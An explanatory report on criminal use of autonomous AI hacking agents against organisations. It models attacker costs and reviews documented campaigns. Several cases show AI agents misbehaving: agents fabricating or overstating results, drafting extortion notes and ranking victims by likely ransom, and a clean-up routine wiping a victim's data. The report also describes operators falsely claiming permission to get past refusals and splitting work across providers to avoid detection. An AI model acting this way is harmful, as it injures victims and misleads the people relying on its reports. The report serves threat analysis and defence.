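# Criminal use of autonomous AI hacking agents against organisations, and what it does to the attacker's costs

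## What an AI hacking agent is and what an intrusion costs

An AI hacking agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model takes an action against a computer system, reads the result and chooses the next step. Since 2025 criminals have used such agents to break into organisations, often many at once. Much of the software was built for legitimate work such as coding or penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Some of the known campaigns were espionage or had no clear motive, but criminals can obtain the same software.

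The operator, the person or group directing the agents, can choose a frontier model or an open-weight model. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Outsiders can usually reach them only through the developer's own service, where the developer charges by the token (a unit of text about as long as a short word) and can close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on suitable hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used. Either kind of model runs within an agent framework, software that gives the model its tools, memory and task and can run several agents together.

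### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first looks for organisations that hold something worth taking, and for the systems they expose to the internet. The intruder gets in by exploiting a flaw in one of those systems or by using a credential, such as a password, key or token. The first machine is seldom the valuable one, so the intruder moves around the network, collecting more credentials and setting up a way to return, and then copies the data out. Making money from the intrusion is a separate job, done through extortion, selling the data or the access, or using stolen payment cards.

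Before AI, skilled people spent most of their hours on the early part of this sequence. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of thirteen major attacks without AI tools. The attacks included the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the Equifax data breach of the same year. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. Preparing the means of attack, such as malicious software or code that exploits a flaw, took about 36% of the resources on average, and reconnaissance took 19%. Delivering the attack and triggering the flaw together took 18%. Installing a foothold and controlling it remotely took less than 10%, and carrying out the intruder's goal took the remaining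 18%. These were exceptional attacks, several of them by states, so the dollar totals are a poor guide to an ordinary break-in. In the large data breaches among them, the effort was spread more evenly across the stages.

The Google researchers concluded from this that frontier AI is dangerous in hacking mainly because it makes the stages of an attack that used to require a lot of money, time or expertise require much less. They call this the cost collapse argument.

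Estimates of the human labour an intrusion takes are rough, even for a fixed exercise. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network would take 20 hours of human work. An earlier AISI paper estimated that the same attack would take an expert 14 hours.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot and a scanner

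*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes an agent as able to pick out the parts of an application that look promising, write and run an exploit for them, and interpret the result, without a script for each possibility. A vulnerability scanner also acts by itself, but only by following rules its programmers wrote. It crawls a website and flags whatever matches a list of known weaknesses, and a person must then work out which flags matter. A chatbot can suggest how to attack a system, but a person still has to spend time typing the commands, reading the output and asking the next question.

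Cairn, a free agent framework that turned up in several criminal campaigns in 2026, shows how the loop works. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) describes an operator giving the framework a starting point and a goal. The agents then alternate between "facts", which they have discovered, and "intents", which they will try next. Every fact goes onto a shared board that all the agents on the task can read, and the operator can add hints.

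Older criminal automation had no such feedback. Worms and botnets repeat the same steps on every machine, so one software patch or one shared signature can stop all of them, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of whom are researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Automation could do simple work at scale, such as sending phishing messages or trying leaked passwords. People still had to do the work that called for judgement, and they can manage only a limited number of intrusions at a time.

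Criminals can use tools built for authorised testing because the two jobs are the same until the end, when the tester writes a report and the criminal takes the data. The software works the same way with or without the owner's permission. The security company Resecurity concluded that criminals can point these tools at real infrastructure "with minimal modification", according to a summary of its analysis in Paganini's *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* (2026). Snorre Fagerland found what looked like legitimate tests alongside criminal ones on exposed Cairn control panels. One person can also mix the two kinds of work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies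 he or she had broken into.

### Degrees of supervision

Hacking agents described as "autonomous" work under varying degrees of human supervision. Under the closest supervision, a person approves every step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) calls this having a human "in the loop". It describes a human who watches and may veto actions as "on the loop", and one whom the system informs after it has acted as "off the loop". Criminals commonly use a looser arrangement in which the operator sets the targets and reviews the results, and the agents carry out the steps in between. With the least supervision, nobody intervenes after launch.

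In much of the hacking that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, people chose the targets and looked over the stolen data, while agents handled reconnaissance, exploitation and copying. The company describes these people as "in the loop", although they did not approve each action. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report also had a pipeline in which agents tested web applications and exploited the flaws they found without supervision.

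People disagree about whether autonomous hacking exists partly because they define "autonomous" differently. Mayoral-Vilches uses the word only for a system that handles every security task in every condition, and wrote in June 2025 that none existed. His main example was XBOW, a penetration tester its makers advertised as "fully autonomous". It had topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people who report flaws, but XBOW's staff had checked the findings before submitting them. That is a fair objection to the advertising, but such checks matter less for crime, because a testing firm that submits false findings loses its reputation, whereas a criminal whose agent chases a flaw that isn't there loses mainly the cost of the attempt. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that offensive research prototypes largely run without human approval, while most defensive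 ones keep a person in charge.

### When an attack pays

Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *p* its chance of success and *V* the average value of a breach to the attacker. An attempt earns *pV* − *c* on average, so attacking pays when

*pV* > *c*, or equally *V* > *c*/*p*.

The break-even value *c*/*p* is also the cost per successful breach, including the cost of failed attempts, because a hundred attempts cost 100*c* and yield 100*p* breaches.

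Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled person spends 20 hours on an attempt, at $50 an hour, and succeeds one time in ten. Then *c* is $1,000, and only targets worth more than $10,000 are profitable to attack. If an agent can make the attempt for $20 and is half as likely to succeed, the break-even value falls to $400. A great many small businesses would become worth attacking, even though the agent fails more often. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) argue more generally in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful.

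The cheaper an attempt is, the larger the share of attacks a defender must block to make attacking unprofitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives this share as 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *b* is what an unblocked attack brings in. If *b* is $10,000 and an attempt costs $1,000, blocking 90% is enough. If an attempt costs $20, the defender has to block 99.8%.

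*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different model, in which the attacker pays once to find a flaw and build an exploit, then profits from each victim. This explains why little-used software used to be fairly safe. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers favoured widely used programs. Little-used software becomes less safe as flaws get cheaper to find.

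They also argue that the unreliability of language models matters little here. If a model's mistakes spoil 10% of attempts, the attacker loses 10% of the value. In the per-attempt formula, this raises the break-even value by about 11%, which is small beside a fiftyfold fall in *c*. The argument assumes that a failure has no consequence beyond the wasted attempt. That is not true against a target that monitors its systems because, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues note, each retry gives the defenders another chance to detect and remove the intruder.

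*V* is easy to overstate, because many breaches bring in nothing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical extortion group that succeeds technically in 10% of attacks and gets paid in 30% of those successes. It would have to launch 400 attacks a year to collect twelve ransoms. At the same 30% payment rate, the human attacker in the invented example would need ransoms averaging about $33,000 to break even, and the agent's operator would need about $1,300.

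The cost *c* has several parts, and AI does not reduce them all.

- Model use is the bill for tokens, or for the hardware if the operator runs an open-weight model. It is partly a matter of choice: AISI found that models got further through its simulated attacks the more tokens they could spend, so an operator can buy a higher *p* with a higher *c*. An operator who steals somebody else's AI account passes the bill to the owner.
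- Servers include the machines that run the agents, the connections that hide where an attack comes from, and storage for what the attacker takes.
- Labour is where agents save most. Some of it remains: building the pipeline, choosing targets, judging which stolen data has a buyer, and negotiating.
- Purchased access means credentials or footholds bought from other criminals. It raises *c* but also raises *p*, since the buyer starts with a way in.
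- The risk of arrest is a cost even in a year when nobody is caught. One can enter it as the chance of arrest multiplied by what the operator would lose. Cheaper tokens do nothing to lower it, and a campaign with hundreds of victims gives the police more to work with.

Published figures seldom include all of these costs. The best-known estimate, from Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), is roughly $50 per successful breach. It covers only tokens, so the campaign cost at least that much per breach if the operator paid for them.

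### How campaigns become known

Most of the evidence comes from developers' account records, from attackers' own servers, or from investigations at the victims.

An AI developer can read what an operator asked its models to do, often over weeks, including the target lists. But it publishes only cases it caught. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so they can't show how common such misuse is. A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe attackers who already split a campaign between models from different companies, so each company sees only part of it. If an attack runs entirely on open-weight models, no provider has any record of it.

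Investigators can find attackers' servers when the owners leave them unsecured. Snorre Fagerland searched commercial indexes of the internet and found more than 20 open Cairn control panels that he judged likely to be malicious. Such records help in working out costs because they include failures as well as successes, but they over-represent careless attackers. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity and supposed that state-sponsored operators know how to secure a dashboard. Another limitation is that the logs are the agents' own account of what they achieved. In a story carried by Claims Journal, Reuters journalists identified victims from the logs and several companies confirmed an incident, but the journalists could not establish how much data the intruder had taken.

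Incident responders, the specialists a victim calls in, have the best view of the damage. Rodriguez and colleagues used responders' records from Mandiant, Google's breach-response business. Such records leave out victims who never noticed the intrusion or never asked for help, and attempts that failed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* reports little data on failed attempts, and *p* cannot be calculated without that data. Responders may also be unable to tell whether a person or an agent sent the commands in a log.

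Many of these sources have something to sell. Resecurity warned about AI attack tools while advising readers to adopt AI-powered security assessment. Fagerland works for NorForge, a security company, and Mayoral-Vilches develops a framework that competes with the XBOW product he criticises. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches abuse. These interests favour publishing large and alarming cases, but they don't make the findings false, and the confirmations from victims are substantial evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues judged that, as of May 2026, policymakers had "almost no empirical basis" for assessing how autonomous operations were changing the threat.

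## The 2025 campaigns run through Claude Code

In 2025 Anthropic described two hacking campaigns whose operators used Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code works from a computer's command line, where it can write programs, run them and act on the output. One operator, tracked by Anthropic as GTG-2002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"), was a criminal who extorted money from victims. Anthropic believes the other, GTG-1002, was a group of spies working for the Chinese state.

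### GTG-2002: data theft and extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who copied organisations' data and threatened to release it unless they paid. Unlike a ransomware gang, this criminal did not encrypt the victims' files. Anthropic estimates that the campaign affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In an interview with The Verge, quoted by OODA Loop, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, Jacob Klein, said such work would once have needed "a team of sophisticated actors".

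The agent worked on every stage from reconnaissance to the ransom note. It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to connect to an employer's network from outside, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. Inside a network, it identified the most important servers, collected credentials and helped the operator reach other machines. It also wrote malware and tried again when a version failed. It copied out data including patient records, bank details, Social Security numbers and export-controlled defence documents.

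The agent then helped turn the data into money. It sorted thousands of personal records and read victims' financial documents to work out how much to demand. It drew up "profit plans" listing several ways to exploit one victim, such as extorting the organisation or individuals named in the data, or selling the data to other criminals. It also wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances and number of employees, threatened trouble with the victim's industry regulators, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. Demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally higher.

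Reading stolen files is slow, so a person working alone would have had to choose between studying one victim's accounts and breaking into the next organisation. The agent saved the attacker labour after the break-in as well as before it. Anthropic did not assess whether the amounts the agent suggested were realistic.

The operator supplied the aim, preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. The operator also had a way into some networks from the start, since Anthropic later wrote that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs. It is less clear who made the decisions during an intrusion. In August Anthropic said Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take, and Klein said it was "executing the operation end-to-end". But the August report also says the agent gave the operator real-time guidance, and in November the company wrote that humans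 had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Most likely, the operator steered each intrusion while the agent planned and carried out the steps.

Anthropic published simulated versions of the agent's session summaries and ransom notes instead of the originals. One simulated summary lists several companies that the operator had given up on before focusing on a government financial institution. Dropping difficult targets makes sense for a criminal with many others to try, but Anthropic didn't say how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate the success rate.

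It also did not report that any victim paid. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* assumes that 30% of victims pay. At that rate, about five of the 17 would have paid, for a total of $375,000 if each paid the lowest demand. If none paid and the criminal found no buyer for the data, the campaign lost money however little the agent cost.

### GTG-1002: espionage against about 30 organisations

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators wanted intelligence rather than a ransom. They targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the group got into roughly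 10% to 20% of its targets.

The group built its own agent framework around Claude Code, which divided an attack into technical tasks, assigned them to several copies of the agent, and tracked progress over days. The operators also lied to the model about the purpose of the work. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing, so the group's main technical contribution was to connect them to the model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a study of 832 banned accounts by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, gave the group the highest possible risk score, even though dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many techniques.

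A person started each attack by entering a target. The agents then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. They stopped for a person's approval before breaking in. Once inside, they collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened, and a person authorised using them to move further into the network. The agents then searched databases and sorted what they found by intelligence value. A person made the final decision about what to copy out and keep. People made perhaps four to six such decisions in each attack, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement of the campaign.

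In one example from the full report, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on approvals. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on approvals. One person could therefore supervise several intrusions at once. The agents also kept detailed records, which let one operator take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once an intrusion had met its first goals.

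Building the framework took much more human work. Klein called it the "hardest part of this entire system" in an interview with CyberScoop, which Tom Uren quotes in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (2025). This is a fixed cost, because the group had to pay it before the first attack and did not have to pay it again for each target. If *F* is the cost of the framework and *n* the number of targets, the cost per successful breach becomes

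*F*/(*np*) + *c*/*p*,

where *c* is still the cost of one attempt and *p* its chance of success.

Suppose the framework takes 500 hours to build at $50 an hour, so *F* is $25,000, and the agent, as in the earlier example, costs $20 per attempt and succeeds one time in twenty. Each breach then costs about $17,000 if there are 30 targets, nearly all of it for the framework, and about $570 if there are 3,000. An attacker who builds a framework from scratch therefore needs many targets, or a few very valuable ones, to make it worthwhile. A state intelligence service may have a few very valuable targets, but most criminals would need many, unless somebody else has already built the framework.

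### False results

Anthropic found that in the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic did not publish an error rate.

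The checking may not have cost much. Suppose that nine out of ten claimed successes are false and that a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Each real success then takes 100 minutes of checking, or about $83 at $50 an hour, which is far less than the 20 hours of skilled work in the earlier example. Some checks are easy to automate, such as testing whether a password opens an account. Checking whether a supposedly secret document is already public is harder. By 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal group was using a workflow that retested the agents' findings for working access before adding them to a report, as Anthropic found in its September 2026 investigation.

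An attacker who makes mistakes can also lose access to the target. Uren argues that this matters little to ransomware gangs, or to states that steal intellectual property from many companies, because they can move on to another victim. An intelligence agency that wants the secrets of one well-guarded person has no substitute target, so it has more reason to work slowly and by hand. If Uren is right, the unreliability of the 2025 agents hindered ordinary crime less than it hindered the most selective spying. Mistakes can still weaken extortion, because a victim who finds a false claim in a ransom note has less reason to believe the rest of it.

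### The 80 to 90 per cent estimate and its critics

Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign without human direction. It based this on the pace of the activity and the number and pattern of requests. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing commands. The agents also took in much more data than they wrote out, which suggested to Anthropic that they were analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic initially announced the speed as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

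Anthropic was inconsistent about what the percentage measures. The full report applies it to "tactical work" but puts the human share at 10% to 20% of "total effort", while the announcement applies it to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, described it as a share of tasks when he testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. In his testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said the human part consisted of reviewing the model's output and directing it, which appears to leave out the labour of building the framework. The percentage also does not match the split of time in the two worked examples, where the operator accounts for somewhere between 1% and 14% of the total.

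Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes several academics who doubted the estimate. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She thought the stages of a complex attack would be hard to link without human checks, and that existing automation could have saved as much work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible, including the invented results and the low success rate, but thought the account was probably overstated, pointing out that state hackers had automated parts of their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, called the attacks themselves "trivial" but thought it significant that the AI had largely organised them.

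Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security also used more cautious language, calling the campaign "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" when they asked Anthropic to testify (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Anthropic staff were among those who told CyberScoop, for *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that effective AI-driven attacks still needed skilled humans.

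Whether agents did 50% or 90% of the work makes a large difference to the attacker's labour costs, although Live Science concluded that it mattered little to most of the experts, because even partial automation makes such campaigns easier to run. If agents do a share *a* of the work, one person can do the work of 1/(1 − *a*) people, which is two people at 50%, five at 80% and ten at 90%. Graham's "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator therefore fits only the top of Anthropic's range. The formula holds only if the agents' work is as good as a person's, which the false results make doubtful.

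Security practitioners also complained that Anthropic had given them almost nothing to check. A report on a hacking campaign usually includes indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other organisations can search their systems for these traces to find out whether the same attacker has been there. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contained none, and did not name the hacking tools or the victims. The Stack, which collected the reactions, quoted a consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value" and contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity's report included indicators for a group that the company believed was using language models. Volexity had inferred this partly from the group's "nonsensical decisions" and partly from the pace and variety of its campaigns.

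Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta, which had released open-weight models, also had an interest in the matter. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American company's model if China was doing so well in AI. But OpenAI had already reported that attackers with suspected links to China had misused its models, so GTG-1002 would not have been the only such group to choose an American one.

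The complaint about evidence has partial answers. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had notified the organisations affected and shared technical indicators with partners, so some defenders could check their systems even though the public could not. He also testified that most of the attempts had failed, which a company trying only to impress would have had little reason to stress. In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several newer cases. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has added the 2025 campaign to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers and their techniques, and attributes it to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". The entry shows that specialists take the case seriously, but it closely follows Anthropic's own description and is not independent confirmation.

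Uren thought the critics who dismissed the campaign for using open-source tools had missed the point, because the innovation was the framework. Open-source tools are easier to detect than custom malware, but he would have expected them here because the campaign looked to him less like a regular intelligence operation than a research project on how to use AI in espionage. His argument supports the importance of the design but not the 80% to 90% estimate, which nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check.

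### The same method in criminal hands

Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that groups with less experience and funding would be able to mount attacks of this kind. In September 2026 it reported that the GTG-1002 operating model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", including states, financially motivated criminals and a politically motivated hacker.

Several kinds of attacker use the method in the published cases, but these cases don't establish that criminals copied the Chinese group, GTG-1002. Anthropic found no connection between the cases, and several of the operators used free agent frameworks that already provided much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

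Free frameworks remove most of the fixed cost. In the worked example, an attacker who downloads a framework instead of spending $25,000 on one pays about $400 per breach with only 30 targets, down from about $17,000. Setting up the software still takes some labour, but a criminal no longer needs thousands of targets to recover the investment.

Anthropic also expects autonomy to make more organisations worth attacking, but this does not necessarily make each attack more harmful. In several of the most serious compromises Anthropic found in 2026, a person directed every step.

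## Lone attackers and small crews using commercial agents in 2026

A commercial coding agent starts work as soon as the user types a request, whereas an attacker who downloads a free framework must first set it up and decide what it should do. In 2026 investigators recovered records from several lone attackers and small crews who used commercial agents, sometimes together with free frameworks. These records are the best evidence yet of how far a paid AI service can replace an attacker's skill.

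### A beginner with a stolen agent

The most detailed account is *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the security research group OALABS. A friend of the group discovered that an intruder was using the friend's server to attack other organisations, and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents had used and the models' written reasoning. OALABS analysed the logs with the help of a program written by Claude. They documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

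OALABS believes the attacker is a young man in Addis Ababa, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). In February he broke into a software developer's server and copied the agent that did most of the work, so he probably paid little or nothing for the model.

The attacker's instructions were often only a few words long, such as "recon this". *Mythos Buster*, a flyingpenguin blog post about the case, reproduces another, full of spelling mistakes, in which he asked whether an attacker had any chance of taking control of a machine. He usually left the method to the agent, whereas the extortionist in the GTG-2002 campaign had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods.

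Claude worked out the steps. It listed the services a target exposed to the internet, looked up publicly known flaws in them, wrote programs to exploit them and checked whether it had gained access. Then it searched for credentials, invoices and financial data. For each company it broke into, it wrote a report in the style of a penetration test, explaining how it got in and estimating the data's value in dollars. In one session it ranked several victims by likely ransom in a document called "Goldmine".

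Codex had a smaller part. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, the attacker used it to research the criminal market for access to hacked networks, review reports, and look into suspicious processes on his own machines. Codex refused some requests, including one to scan a live target without authorisation, but refusals were rare. The attacker told the agents that he had permission for the work. OALABS counted nine policy violations recorded by Claude and one by Codex, most of them when he asked how to make money from what he had stolen.

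The attacker supplied the targets, the goals and some of the credentials. He was also persistent. He ran more than 1,000 sessions, an average of over 70 for each of the 14 known victims, although some of the sessions had nothing to do with hacking.

He seems to have gained very little from the hacking. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that he tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed. OALABS found nothing in the logs to confirm that he had sold any data, collected a ransom or stolen any money. Claude had suggested several ways to profit, including extortion and selling access, but the dollar values in its reports were only its own estimates. He asked Codex about the market for stolen access, which suggests that he didn't already know a buyer.

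He also revealed his identity in his session logs, which he left on a server belonging to someone else. In one session he asked Claude to help edit his CV, which included his full name, location and education. In another, while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. An agent can fill in the missing steps of a task, but this attacker apparently never considered how much others could learn about him from its logs.

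That mistake adds to the attacker's costs. If it gave him a one-in-ten chance of an arrest that would cost him $20,000, his expected loss would be $2,000, or about $140 for each of the 14 companies, even if the agent was free.

### Four other campaigns

Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker, or a small group, had compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. These Fortinet devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February, an average of about 15 devices a day. According to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Amazon judged the attacker to have limited technical ability and no link to any state-backed group.

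Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker used AI to plan, manage and carry out the campaign but did not exploit any software flaw. The firewalls' owners had left their management ports open to the internet, with weak credentials and no multi-factor authentication. Criminals were automating password guessing long before language models, so AI probably made the least difference at the first login. A compromised firewall only gives an attacker a way into a network, so the figure of 600 does not show how many owners lost data or money.

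The second campaign used a tool called Bissa scanner. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026) described an unsecured server from which an unidentified attacker had scanned millions of targets for React2Shell, a known flaw in software for building websites. The attacker exploited the flaw more than 900 times and collected passwords, keys and other secrets from the victims. According to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, the server had been active since at least September 2025 and held more than 13,000 files.

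An automated pipeline exploited the flaw, scored the results and alerted the operator to successes. Claude Code and OpenClaw, a free AI agent, helped the operator exploit systems and coordinate the work. After the automated stage, the operator sorted the systems by value and checked that the stolen data was genuine.

An attacker would not send an agent to every target in a campaign like this, since a simple scanning program costs far less. If 900 out of at least two million attempts succeed, the success rate is below one in 2,000. At $20 per attempt, an agent would cost more than $40,000 per breach, while a scanner that costs a hundredth of a cent per target would cost about 20 cents. Agents are better value for building and repairing the scanner, or for working through the few hundred systems it has broken into.

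The third case involves Aurora, a Russian-speaking ransomware group. The security company Gambit Security found that one of its operators had used Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports ten victims between April and late May 2026. Reuters, which reviewed the material, reported at least seven confirmed breaches.

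The agent scanned victims' networks, set up connections to them and recommended ways to attack. At one company it suggested a well-known hacking tool and rated the chance of success "VERY HIGH", according to the Reuters story in Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. OODA Loop compares the operator to a junior intruder "with a senior engineer on call". The agent's attempts did not always succeed, and Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether every breach led to data theft and an extortion attempt.

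The comparison may be unfair to the operator. CloudSEK, another security company, examined an exposed directory that contained Cursor chats and Aurora's encryption program. It found that the operator filed results neatly by organisation, reused a set method for taking over Windows networks, and ran the encryption program personally. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, has linked the operator's payment trail to more than one victim, so at least some victims appear to have paid. Nobody has shown that any victim paid the beginner in Addis Ababa.

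Gambit's second investigation concerned a payment card thief who gave instructions in Chinese. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of online retailers since July 2026. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and got into at least 27 companies, some more deeply than others. The operator took at least 600,000 unexpired card records, all from two companies, and put card-stealing code on the websites of five companies. The operator also gained at least some access to a large American airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company.

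This operator combined a commercial model with free software. The Strix framework searched for flaws and the Cairn framework carried out the break-ins, both using open-weight models. A third framework, Hermes, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and let the operator launch attacks and direct what happened after a break-in. Strix did 633 hours of scanning on 138 machines in 195 hours of real time, running about three scans at once on average. Getting in generally took less than a day.

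The $25 in the title is the average cost of examining a target, not of breaching one. According to the operator's accounts, 101 completed scans averaged $25.46 each and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. If each of the 105 attacks in September cost about that much and 27 of them succeeded, the model cost per successful breach was about $99. Sela estimates the whole model bill at $12,000 to $18,000. Dividing this by the 27 companies gives $440 to $670 per breach, which is too high because the operator had breached tens of other companies since July.

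Even $670 is small compared with the possible income. If the operator could sell the 600,000 card records for ten cents each, the sale would bring in $60,000, more than three times the highest estimate of the model bill. But these records came from only two victims, and an operator who happened to miss those two would have made much less profit that summer.

### What still took skill

flyingpenguin sums up the OALABS case by writing that the attacker typed a few prompts and "Old Claude did the rest." Anthropic makes a more careful point about what investigators can infer. They used to take sophisticated work as a sign of an experienced team or a state, and the company wrote in September 2026 that sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind an operation. Well-written attack code may now come from somebody who could not have written any of it.

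The Addis Ababa case supports this only for breaking in through flaws that have already been published. Matching a service to a known flaw and adapting code to exploit it used to take training, and the agent did both for somebody who appeared to have very little. Finding a new flaw in well-maintained software is much harder, and his breaches don't show that an agent can do it for a beginner. flyingpenguin also concludes that he did not need a frontier model, since his models were at least a generation old by June. But both models came from leading developers, and the logs are not evidence of how a much weaker model would have done.

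Easy targets explain much of these attackers' success. The FortiGate attacker needed only weak passwords, and the Bissa operator needed only websites with a particular unpatched flaw. Some criminals do as well against such targets without AI. Lawfare describes FulcrumSec, an extortion group that gets in through exposed credentials, unpatched applications and badly configured storage. It claims 25 victims, more than the 14 companies in the OALABS case. The group doesn't need AI to break in, but uses it afterwards to analyse the stolen data and put more pressure on victims in negotiations.

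Unlike FulcrumSec's members, however, the attacker in Addis Ababa apparently did not know these simple techniques. The agent substituted for knowledge that thousands of people already have. Using agents this way mainly increases the number of people who can attack poorly defended organisations. Amazon's chief security officer, quoted by CRN, similarly said that AI makes "certain types of attacks" more accessible to less sophisticated people and lets them work at greater scale.

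The retail campaign is harder to explain by easy targets. Sela found that Cairn chose its route by probing each company, so the routes mostly differed between victims, and that one route combined at least ten steps across several systems. A scanner looking for a single flaw could not have done this, and a skilled person probably could not have done it at dozens of companies within a week. Sela thinks the agents kept trying for longer than most human attackers would.

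The retail operator had some skill, though. Sela counted 1,951 instructions typed into Hermes across 260 sessions. Many only told the agent to start, but others took some expertise. The operator asked whether a report contained anything worth pursuing, picked which weakness to test first, and noticed when the agent had put code in the wrong place on a page. Hermes could also draw on 78 written attack procedures. The agents still made at least one serious mistake, when a clean-up routine destroyed a victim's data. That also hurts the thief, because a company that loses its data will start looking for the cause.

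Sela calls the campaign "almost entirely unattended", which is true of the break-ins but less true of the whole operation. If the operator spent an average of two minutes on each instruction, including reading the agent's answer, the work took 65 hours, worth about $3,250 at the $50 an hour used in earlier examples. At five minutes each, it comes to more than $8,000, around half the model bill. Agents had cut the labour per target to a few instructions, but across hundreds of targets that still added up to weeks of work.

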